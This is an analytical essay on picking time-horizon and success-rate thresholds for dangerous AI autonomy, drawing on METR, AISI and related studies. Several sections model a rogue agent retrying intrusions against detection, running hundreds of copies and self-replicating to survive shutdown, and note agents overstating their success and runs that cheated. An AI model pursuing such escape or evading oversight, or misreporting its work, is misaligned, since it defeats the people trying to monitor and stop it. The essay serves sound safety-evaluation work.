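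The best models have probably already reached "a week at 50%", so anyone who adopts that threshold today should have a response ready. It makes sense as a trigger for closer investigation, but it would have given a false alarm if used as a sign that an agent no longer needs people.

### A working month

Kwa and colleagues chose a task length of one month to forecast AI that could produce great economic value on its own and might be capable of catastrophic actions. They counted a month as 167 working hours, because people can't work around the clock. One of their two reasons for choosing a month came from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is as capable as people in all areas. Ngo thought that treating AGI as a single threshold was becoming less useful as it got closer, so he defined a scale based on time instead.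 A system is a "*t*-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task.

| Time the experts get | Examples of work at which the AI must beat most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, running scientific experiments |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system, making novel scientific discoveries |
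| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo based the scale mainly on the intuition that staying coherent over time is very hard, even for people. Long tasks also take an AI further from the situations it met in training, and training on them takes more computing power and calendar time. Ngo said the framework's value would depend on how well it fitted events. He predicted that at the end of 2025 the best people would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours at that time is consistent with his prediction.

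Kwa and colleagues borrowed the one-month unit because a one-month AGI would have to outdo people at economically valuable work such as founding startups and writing large applications. But a one-month time horizon is much easier to reach than one-month AGI. It requires an agent to complete half of the month-long software tasks in a test suite, while a one-month AGI must outdo most experts at most kinds of intellectual work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast covered only software, but argued that AI abilities in different areas have tended to rise together, so an agent with a one-month software horizon might be quite capable elsewhere too. That is a reason for concern, though it doesn't show that such an agent could found a company.

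Their other reason, which doesn't depend on Ngo, is that new employees often begin to finish their onboarding and do valuable work after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon could perhaps learn the background to a job as a new employee does, and then do work that only insiders can do now. Inside knowledge saves a lot of time. In METR's repair jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a maintainer could do a newcomer's 167-hour month of work in 9 to 33 hours, and the newcomer spends most of the month learning. An agent that can learn the background itself gets past much of what protects an organisation from capable outsiders.

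The onboarding argument, however, could also support a cutoff slightly shorter than a month or longer than a year, because the source Kwa and colleagues cite gives onboarding times from a few weeks to more than a year. They also concluded only that they could not rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks, even at a 50% success rate, would transform society and might be able to cause catastrophic harm. A cutoff based on that conclusion reflects one team's uncertainty rather than an estimate of how long any particular catastrophe would take to carry out.

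Of the lengths considered here, a month has the best published argument for it, subject to those limits. It is also close enough to current capabilities to be a useful threshold, since the task length reported for GPT-6 Astra would need to double about twice to reach it.

### Years

Ngo's scale effectively ends at one year, where AI would beat experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", considers task lengths towards this end of the range when forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. The argument for such a long threshold is that a company's programmers maintain large systems for years, remember the reasons for earlier decisions and coordinate with each other. An agent that finishes month-long projects half the time might leave much of that work undone.

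A requirement in years describes full automation better than a month does, but it is a poor warning line, partly because the trend may not stay a straight line on a logarithmic scale for that long. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. To get there, horizons would have to start growing faster than exponentially at some point. Going from one year to ten takes 3.3 doublings. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, a model might pass both lengths almost together, and the choice between them would matter little. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that there is very little data on this. In the AI Futures Project's model, adjusting only the setting for how the difficulty of each doubling changes can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

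The required length also depends on how widely and how reliably the AI must perform. In the discussion under Ngo's post, one commenter expected AI to be automating huge portions of AI research once it could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks that take a person 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The agents of 2026 have far longer 50% horizons, but a 50% horizon requires success in only half of a set of software tasks. A research project consists largely of half-hour pieces, so an AI that almost never failed at any of them could do much of the work. A forecaster who requires half-hour tasks and one who requires tasks thousands of times longer, lasting years, can therefore have a similar AI in mind.

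### Does danger need one long task?

All of these proposals assume that a dangerous project is a single long task, and that an agent with a short horizon therefore can't complete it. But Ngo argues that projects that take people much longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into smaller tasks that don't require an understanding of the whole. If he is right, an agent with a one-week horizon could finish a six-month project one week at a time.

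Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, or six working months, and consists of 25 parts that each take a 40-hour week. The agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, so it succeeds at half of the parts. In the first version of the project, the agent moves an old accounting program to a new programming language, one module at a time. Each new module should produce the same output as the old one, so anyone can tell at once whether a part has worked.

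Without those checks, the agent would have to get all 25 parts right the first time, and its chance of doing so would be 0.5²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. With them, it can discard a failure and try again. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, allowing up to five attempts per part gives a 97% chance of completing any one part and a 45% chance of completing the project. Allowing up to ten attempts per part raises the chance for the whole project to 98%. The agent would then almost always complete a project 25 times as long as its horizon, using about 50 attempts on average.

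Real attempts are not independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If the same holds for week-long parts, the agent will get stuck on about eight of the 25. Someone must do those parts or split them into smaller ones, which might take up to 320 of the 1,000 hours. The agent still can't complete the project alone, but with its help one engineer can do it in a third of the time.

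In the second version, the agent designs a new kind of sensor. Its work in week 20 depends on measurements from week 3, ideas that failed in week 8 and the understanding it built up along the way. An agent that starts each part afresh must first relearn what came before. Suppose relearning takes a tenth as long as the earlier work did. By week 11 it takes 40 hours, as long as the new work itself, and by week 25 it takes 96. The last "week-long" part is then a 136-hour task for a newcomer, which is more than three times the agent's horizon and not far short of a working month. Relearning adds 1,200 hours to the whole project. The project may also lack a clear check at the end of each week, so a mistake in week 3 could stay hidden until week 20 and ruin all the work after it.

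A commenter on Ngo's post described a case like this from experience. While helping to design an unusual type of lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the commenter spent a month or two working out how to think about the device. After that, if someone suggested a weaker laser, the commenter could list the consequences for the device's performance and some ways to deal with them within a second, but this depended on the earlier work. The commenter doubted that a language model could get the same understanding from notes, reasoning that a model can do things with knowledge gained in training that it can't do with text it is given to read.

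Ngo replied that his scale already covered the case, because spending a month on new lidar research is a one-month task. The commenter argued more broadly that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but an AI could divide up the pages. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise assume. He also doubted that summarising the book would be so easy, because an expert given a month would draw connections across the whole book.

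The commenter also predicted that language models would not be able to do lidar research of this kind without new algorithms. Even if that prediction fails, the example shows that whether a project can be split depends on how much of what the agent learns can go into notes that a fresh copy can use. If good notes remove almost all the relearning, the sensor project becomes much more like the accounting one. Someone also has to find the split. In mathematics this is often the hardest part of a proof, and it requires an understanding of the whole that isn't needed to work on the separate pieces.

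METR's definition excludes projects that many people could do in parallel. Work that one agent must do in order, but can check and hand over at each stage, is harder to classify. The most useful length for a warning line is that of the longest part of the dangerous project that can't be split, including the work of planning the split. The required length is therefore shorter when other people do the planning and checking. An AI company can divide the work for its research agents and build automatic tests, so agents with week-long horizons could contribute to projects that take many months. A rogue agent must plan the operation and notice its mistakes itself, so it could accomplish less with the same horizon.

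### What a three-year horizon would mean

Horizons of months or years are also hard to interpret because people's longest jobs are rarely self-contained, as METR's tasks are. In a METR task, the agent gets its instructions at the start and works alone until it finishes. Most work that takes people months involves colleagues and a manager who looks at half-finished work and changes the plan.

The METR author gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon. This could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project if it gets as much feedback from a manager as the person would, or that it can do the job with no feedback at all. The author concludes that there is no right answer, because METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person during the work. The difference matters a great deal for a cutoff, because an AI that needs a manager every week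 still has someone who could notice that it is doing harm, unlike one that works alone for three years.

More tasks of the same kind would not settle the question, and timing people on tasks this long is hardly possible. If three professionals each spent a working year on one task, they would use about 6,000 hours, more than twice the 2,529 hours of human work behind the entire 2025 paper. A month-long task with three testers would take about 500 hours. Evaluators could time people on a few of those, but for tasks of a year or more they would have to rely on estimates of how long the work takes, and nobody has agreed on the rules about feedback for such tasks. A cutoff in months should therefore state how much help the agent gets while it works, such as "a month's work with no human feedback after the first instructions".

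## Choosing the success rate: when half is enough and when it is not

METR reports horizons at 50% mainly for statistical reasons. Toby Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that 50% is the easiest rate to estimate robustly. It is not a judgement about how often an agent must succeed to cause a catastrophe, so anyone setting a cutoff has to make that judgement separately. The right rate depends on what happens after a failure, including whether the agent gets another try, whether defenders have noticed the attempt, whether the agent realises that it failed, and whether the failure ruins its earlier work.

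### Retries and detection

Suppose a rogue agent is trying to break into a server. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *c*, defenders catch the agent and stop it for good. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the agent tries again from the same position. If *P* is its chance of getting in eventually, then

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *c*) × *P*, so *P* = *p* / (*p* + *c*).

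An agent that keeps trying until it gets in or is detected, with a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection per attempt, has an 83% chance of getting in. If its success rate is only 5%, that chance falls to 33%, but it returns to 83% if the risk of detection also falls to 1%. Only the ratio of success to detection matters, so we can't call a success rate safe or dangerous without estimating how likely defenders are to notice a failure.

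The investment firm Greenfield Growth argues that a model that succeeds one time in twenty may already be useful to someone who can run thousands of cheap attempts in parallel. It cites a hacking challenge by the security company Irregular that no tested model could solve in February. By April, a success cost about $2,000 in computing, and by June several models could solve it reliably for about $20. This is only one challenge, but it shows how quickly the cost of a success can fall.

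More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. In an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most of the attacker's roughly 17,000 actions failed, according to SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*. One path worked, and a human attacker could not have kept up so many failed attempts for days. But Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection picked up the first signals. To have at least a 50% chance of taking 17,000 actions unnoticed, an attacker needs a detection risk no higher than about 1 in 24,500 per action. This calculation assumes that detection ends the operation, which is too optimistic if defenders notice only after the damage is done.

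### Ten stages in a row

Most operations have several stages. Suppose an operation has ten, and the agent gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each stage 50% of the time, its chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. It needs a success rate of 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%, at every stage to have a 50% chance of completing the operation.

Retries improve the agent's chance of completing the operation. With a 50% success rate and a 10% risk of detection per attempt, the agent has an 83% chance of getting through each stage and a 16% chance of getting through all ten. That is 165 times the chance without retries, but the operation still usually fails. For an even chance of completing it at the same success rate per attempt, the detection risk would have to be no more than 3.6% per attempt.

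In METR's data, long tasks seem to behave somewhat like such chains. Ord found that the 2025 results roughly fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. In that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. We would expect this pattern if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that must all succeed and agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. Ord calls the evidence suggestive and had not formally compared the model with METR's own curve.

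Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on real chains of this kind. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent must attack after getting initial access, and one of them takes 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If each step had allowed only one try, these results would imply success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step. The agents' success rates per try were probably lower than that, because they could correct mistakes along the way and nobody was defending the networks.

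### Failures that the agent misses

An agent can retry only if it knows that it failed. If it mistakes a failure for a success, it moves on and the operation fails later. Let *u* be the probability that an attempt fails without the agent noticing. Such a failure ends the operation, as detection does, so the chance of getting through a stage becomes *p* / (*p* + *c* + *u*).

Models from around the start of 2026 overestimated how often their own work was correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software repairs, then asked other agents running on the same model how likely each repair was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but 35% of its repairs worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% against 27%.

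The agents were hardly less confident about bad repairs than about good ones, which makes their general overconfidence more harmful. When comparing a good repair with a bad one, the reviewing agents rated the good one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed repairs that they confidently approved fell from 72% to 45%. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, which made their job harder than an intruder's often is, since an intruder can test a stolen password by trying to log in.

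Later agents did better on a different kind of work. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot and had to judge from camera images and other feedback whether they had completed a task. The Astra agent wrongly claimed success on 15% of its failed attempts, and two agents using Claude Opus did so on 34% and 27%. If the agent in the ten-stage example missed 15% of its harmless failures, its overall chance of success would fall from 16% to 6%. If it missed 34%, the chance would fall to 2%.

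### Tasks that never work

The retry formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. But GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and it either always passed or always failed each of the others.

Suppose each of the ten stages is equally likely to be certain, impossible or variable for the agent, and the variable ones work as before, with 50% success and 10% detection per attempt. The agent's chance of getting through a stage is then (1 + 0 + 0.83) / 3, or 61%, and its chance of getting through all ten is 0.7%. Removing detection raises this only to 1.7%, which is the chance that none of the ten stages is impossible.

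| Assumption about each stage | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing ten |
|---|---|---|
| One try, 50% success | 50% | 0.1% |
| One try, 93.3% success | 93.3% | 50% |
| One try, 99% success | 99% | 90% |
| Retries, 50% success and 10% detection per attempt | 83% | 16% |
| The same, but the agent misses 15% of its harmless failures | 76% | 6% |
| The same, but the agent misses 34% of its harmless failures | 68% | 2% |
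| Retries, with a third of stages certain and a third impossible | 61% | 0.7% |

The last row understates the chance of success if the agent can get around an impossible stage. If every stage had two unrelated routes and nobody was watching, the agent would fail a stage only when both routes were impossible, which happens one time in nine. Its chance of completing ten stages would be 31%. Real networks often have more than two ways in, and the intruder at Hugging Face needed only one to work.

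METR has estimated the most that a variety of approaches could add. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent it had tested on each task. This composite had a 50% horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR considers the 10-hour figure much too high because the calculation uses the luckiest agent's result on each task, chosen after the results are known, and may include runs that cheated. An attacker would also need some way to recognise the best attempt.

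Newer models still get different results on repeated attempts at the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One benchmark tests general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and the other simulates customer service. For a task with success rate *r*, the paper scored consistency as (2*r* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a problem.

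Inconsistency makes an agent less useful for ordinary work, but it can make an attacker that keeps retrying more dangerous. If two agents both average 50%, retries help the one whose results vary from run to run more than the one that always fails on the same half of the tasks.

### The argument for a low rate

Retrying takes time, but an operator can also run many copies at once. If each copy has a 16% chance of completing the ten-stage operation, four independent copies have slightly better than even odds that at least one will succeed. Even at 0.1% per copy, about 710 copies are enough for even odds. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the fastest run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, 710 runs would cost about $35,500, which many criminal groups could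 afford.

Copies that make more copies need even less reliability. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of setting up two others before someone shuts it down, and otherwise leaves none. The probability *q* that one copy's line of descendants dies out satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², which gives two thirds. If ten copies start out independently, about two thirds of their lines will die out on average, but the chance that all ten do is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

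All of these figures assume that copies fail independently, which may not be true of copies of one model. They tend to make the same mistakes, so a stage that is impossible for one is probably impossible for the others. Defenders who catch one copy may also learn how to find the rest. If the first detection exposes every copy, many copies may be little better than one, and could be worse because their activity is easier to notice. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the copies different methods, accounts and suppliers, but planning that is a hard task.

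### The argument for near-certainty

METR expects rogue replication to need high reliability because people would keep trying to stop it. If a rogue agent has to carry out one risky operation a week, and a single failure would end it, a 99% success rate per operation gives it a 59% chance of lasting a year, while a 95% rate gives it a 7% chance.

According to a METR author's piece on the limits of time horizons, some work isn't worth automating until an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to find. Rabanser and colleagues also want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

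The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a broader objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR put at 16 hours or more in May. He called 50% a low bar, said reliability was the key problem with generative AI, and noted that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. The choice of rate makes a large difference, since METR put the same model's 80% horizon at only about three hours. But Marcus was mainly arguing that AI was not close to general intelligence or to replacing large numbers of workers, whereas METR was asking whether an agent could survive against opponents.

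Someone setting a warning line should be careful with reliability standards borrowed from products. Rabanser and colleagues take theirs from fields such as aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In those fields harm comes from failure, whereas a rogue agent does harm by succeeding, so an agent much too unreliable to sell may be reliable enough to attack. The product standard fits automated research better, because a developer will hand over its work only to agents it can trust or easily check.

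On some tasks, models have gone from never succeeding to succeeding routinely within one generation. AISI's Zero Energy range requires a chain of difficult steps, and it has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards turned off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve don't establish a 99% success rate, because at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as low as 78%. Still, for an operation like this one, models might cross 50% and 99% at nearly the same time, so a cutoff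 at 50% might give hardly any more warning than a cutoff at 99%.

Nobody can yet test a general cutoff at 99%. The METR author estimates that such a test would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. AISI uses 80% for its cybersecurity time horizons, which is more demanding than METR's headline rate. Still, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each stage would have only an 11% chance of completing ten stages without retries.

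### How often people succeed

Another weakness of any fixed rate is that people fail long tasks too. On METR's longer tasks in 2025, only about half of the human attempts succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore proposes measuring the longest tasks at which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human testers.

The method uses METR's S-shaped curve for both the agent and the people and finds where the two cross. If the agent has 50% horizon *h* and slope β, and the people have *h*ₚ and βₚ, the curves cross at the task length *t* for which

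log *t* = (β × log *h* − βₚ × log *h*ₚ) / (β − βₚ).

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.58. The human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.39. The curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable on tasks shorter than that, but the testers did better on longer ones because their success rate fell more slowly with task length.

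The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030. (These dates fit a calendar month of about 730 hours, not the 167-hour working month that METR uses.) The human-relative horizon grows faster largely because its formula divides by β − βₚ. As an agent's slope approaches the human one, this difference shrinks towards zero and the crossing point rises sharply. An agent that matches the human slope and does better on short tasks is ahead at every length, so it has no crossing point.

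Claude Opus 4.5 nearly reached that point. Its slope was 0.40 against 0.38 for the testers, which put its human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this figure literally, since both curves are close to zero for such long tasks. It then recalculates the horizon assuming that properly motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% predicted by the testers' curve. This lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The measure is not ready to be used as a cutoff, because one assumption about the testers can change it from more than 800,000 years to about 36 minutes.

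The predicted date for AI overtaking people at every task length is less sensitive to the assumed human success rate. Using a curve that grows faster than exponentially, the essay gives September 2026 for METR's actual testers, December 2026 if people succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed at 80%. But the essay acknowledges that the case for that curve depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. Extending the trend in OpenAI's slopes alone gives about 2029.

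The human data is the weakest part of the comparison. METR considers its testers' success rates a poor guide to what people can do, because testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task and had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The tasks also took less than a day or so, so any claim about human reliability over a month is an extrapolation.

A commenter on the essay also raised a problem with the agents' curves. Slopes had not changed consistently from one model to the next, and the commenter suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 had a flat curve because it did surprisingly badly on some shorter tasks. If so, part of its very long 50% horizon came from a weakness, since failing more short tasks flattens the curve and can move the point where it crosses 50% further out. The essay's author replied that OpenAI's models showed a statistically significant trend in slope, and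 that Claude still did better than the testers on short tasks. Even if both points are true, they don't rule out the commenter's explanation.

Ord had noticed earlier that human success declined slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant chance of failure per minute, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, which would be an important difference. The slow decline could also come from averaging over people of different ability. Weaker testers cause many of the failures on short tasks, while stronger ones keep the average up on long tasks, so the combined curve can fall more slowly than any one person's. An agent's curve describes a single model, so comparing the two slopes is risky.

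With better human data, this standard would suit automated research, where a developer is choosing between an agent and an employee. If employees succeed at only 30% of some kind of month-long project, a 50% cutoff for agents will come too late. The human rate matters much less for rogue replication, because an agent that fails more often than a skilled criminal could still do great harm if it can make enough attempts.

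## Converting a horizon from one success rate to another

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success, so there is no published figure to compare with a cutoff such as "a day at 99%". Converting a published horizon to 99% requires an assumption about how quickly an agent's success rate rises as tasks get shorter. The usual assumptions give nearly the same horizons around 50%, but the horizons they give at 99% can differ by a factor of thirty. The examples below start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly what press reports give for GPT-6 Astra.

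### A constant risk of failure

The simplest rule comes from Ord's 2025 model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate, and here it never changes. The success rate therefore halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

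*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Setting this equal to a success rate *p* and taking logarithms gives the horizon at that rate:

*H*(*p*) = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 12 hours 53 minutes and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. As a check, 40 hours contains about 69 stretches of 35 minutes, and the chance of succeeding on all of them is 0.99⁶⁹, or one half. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is three and a half minutes.

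This rule needs only one measured number, and it can be tested against METR's 80% horizons. The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter rather than the third that the rule predicts. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the measurements. The gap has been wider for most leading models since.

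### The logistic curve

METR's own curve also depends on its slope, β. Without its logarithms, the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

and solving for *t* gives the conversion that METR (2026) uses:

*H*(*p*) = *h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/β)

(This β goes with natural logarithms. GPT-5's value of 0.56, for logarithms to base 2, becomes 0.81.)

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/4 at an 80% success rate, 1/99 at 99% and 1/999 at 99.9%. Someone who knows both published horizons doesn't need to work out β. If the 50% horizon is *R* times as long as the 80% horizon, then *R* = 4^(1/β), and

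*H*(99%) = *h* / *R*^3.31 and *H*(99.9%) = *h* / *R*^4.98

If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then the 99% horizon is 1/207 of the 50% horizon. For an agent whose 50% horizon is 40 hours, that is about 12 minutes, a third of what the constant-hazard rule gives. The same agent's 99.9% horizon is 47 seconds.

The exponent of 3.31 makes this conversion very sensitive to *R*. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, doubling *R* from 5 to 10 cuts the 99% horizon about tenfold, from 12 minutes to 70 seconds. An error in the 80% horizon that would hardly matter on METR's graph can therefore make the 99% estimate far too high or too low.

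### Measured ratios

Kwa and colleagues put the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at four to six, but it has ranged more widely since. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the logistic conversion to each pair of published figures.

| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original suite | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
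| GPT-5, suite 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 | 24 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5, suite 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 23 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, suite 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | 19 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), suite 1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at most 4 minutes |

For Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 to 18 hours would put the ratio between 5 and 6.

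The last column is not a believable history of AI reliability. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same suite, the 50% horizon more than tripled and the 80% horizon more than doubled, yet the implied 99% horizon got shorter. It then jumped about tenfold with Mythos Preview. These swings come mostly from small changes in the fitted slope, which the conversion magnifies. (METR's regularization mistake also made the January ratios, for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, somewhat too high.)

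METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% one. METR's piece on the limits of time horizons, by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, explains that the curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails.

The reverse also happens, as METR showed with an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. METR changed all of those failures to successes and refitted the curve. Although the results had improved, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about 10 to less than 5.

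This happens because the fitting method weights a failure ten times as heavily when the curve predicted 99.9% success as when it predicted 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, and because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the estimated 50% horizon gets longer. A commenter had suspected this effect in Opus 4.5, but METR's experiment found a large change only for Opus 4.6.

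METR tried fitting all models with the same slope, and this predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative, including the official method. If all models share a slope, they also share a ratio, and the differences in the table are mostly noise. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a ratio of about 5.2 and a 99% horizon of around 2 minutes instead of 19 seconds.

Errors in the human times similarly bias the 80% horizon down and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon up. METR estimated this bias by adding extra noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise. The adjustment lowers the official ratio for Opus 4.6 from about 10 to 6, though METR considers the result very uncertain. A ratio of about 5 is therefore a better default than the one published for a single model, particularly a model near the limit of the test suite.

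### A declining risk of failure

If an agent's hazard rate were constant, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Every ratio in the table is higher than that. One possible explanation is that the risk is greatest at the start of a task and falls as the agent makes progress. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's rule:

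*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*), so *H*(*p*) = *h* × (ln *p* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard rule. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers.

This led Ord to accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong, because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. He took 0.6 as typical. With that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed at 35% of 80-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. It would succeed at 84% of 4-hour tasks, compared with 93% under a constant hazard, and its 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes.

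Better models had lower hazard rates throughout, but Hamilton found no sign that *k* changed with a model's size or ability. If *k* stays the same, the conversion factor does too, and the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon. METR also expects horizons at very high success rates to follow the published trend. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the 50% and 80% trends come from the same fitted curves.

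The Weibull curve doesn't fit METR's data better than the logistic one. Hamilton compared them for 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. A combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Ord still leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it a more plausible account of how failures happen, but he stresses that the choice matters a great deal, because when both curves are fitted to the data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's.

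The table converts the same 40-hour horizon with each rule.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 12 h 53 min | 35 min | 3.5 min |
| Logistic, ratio of 4 | 10 h | 24 min | 2.4 min |
| Logistic, ratio of 5 | 8 h | 12 min | 47 s |
| Weibull, ratio of 5 (*k* about 0.7) | 8 h | 6 min | 13 s |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6 h 3 min | 2 min | 3 s |
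| Logistic, ratio of 10 | 4 h | 70 s | 1.5 s |

The two curves with a ratio of 5 give the same horizons at 50% and 80% success but differ by a factor of two at 99% and by more than three at 99.9%, so even perfect measurements of the two published horizons would not determine the horizon at these higher success rates.

The same factors can convert a cutoff into the 50% horizon needed to reach it. If the cutoff is a 99% success rate on eight-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, or a little over three working months. Under the logistic curve, the required horizon is about ten working months with a ratio of 5 and about eight years with a ratio of 10. People who agree on the cutoff and on every published measurement could therefore still disagree about whether agents are close to reaching it.

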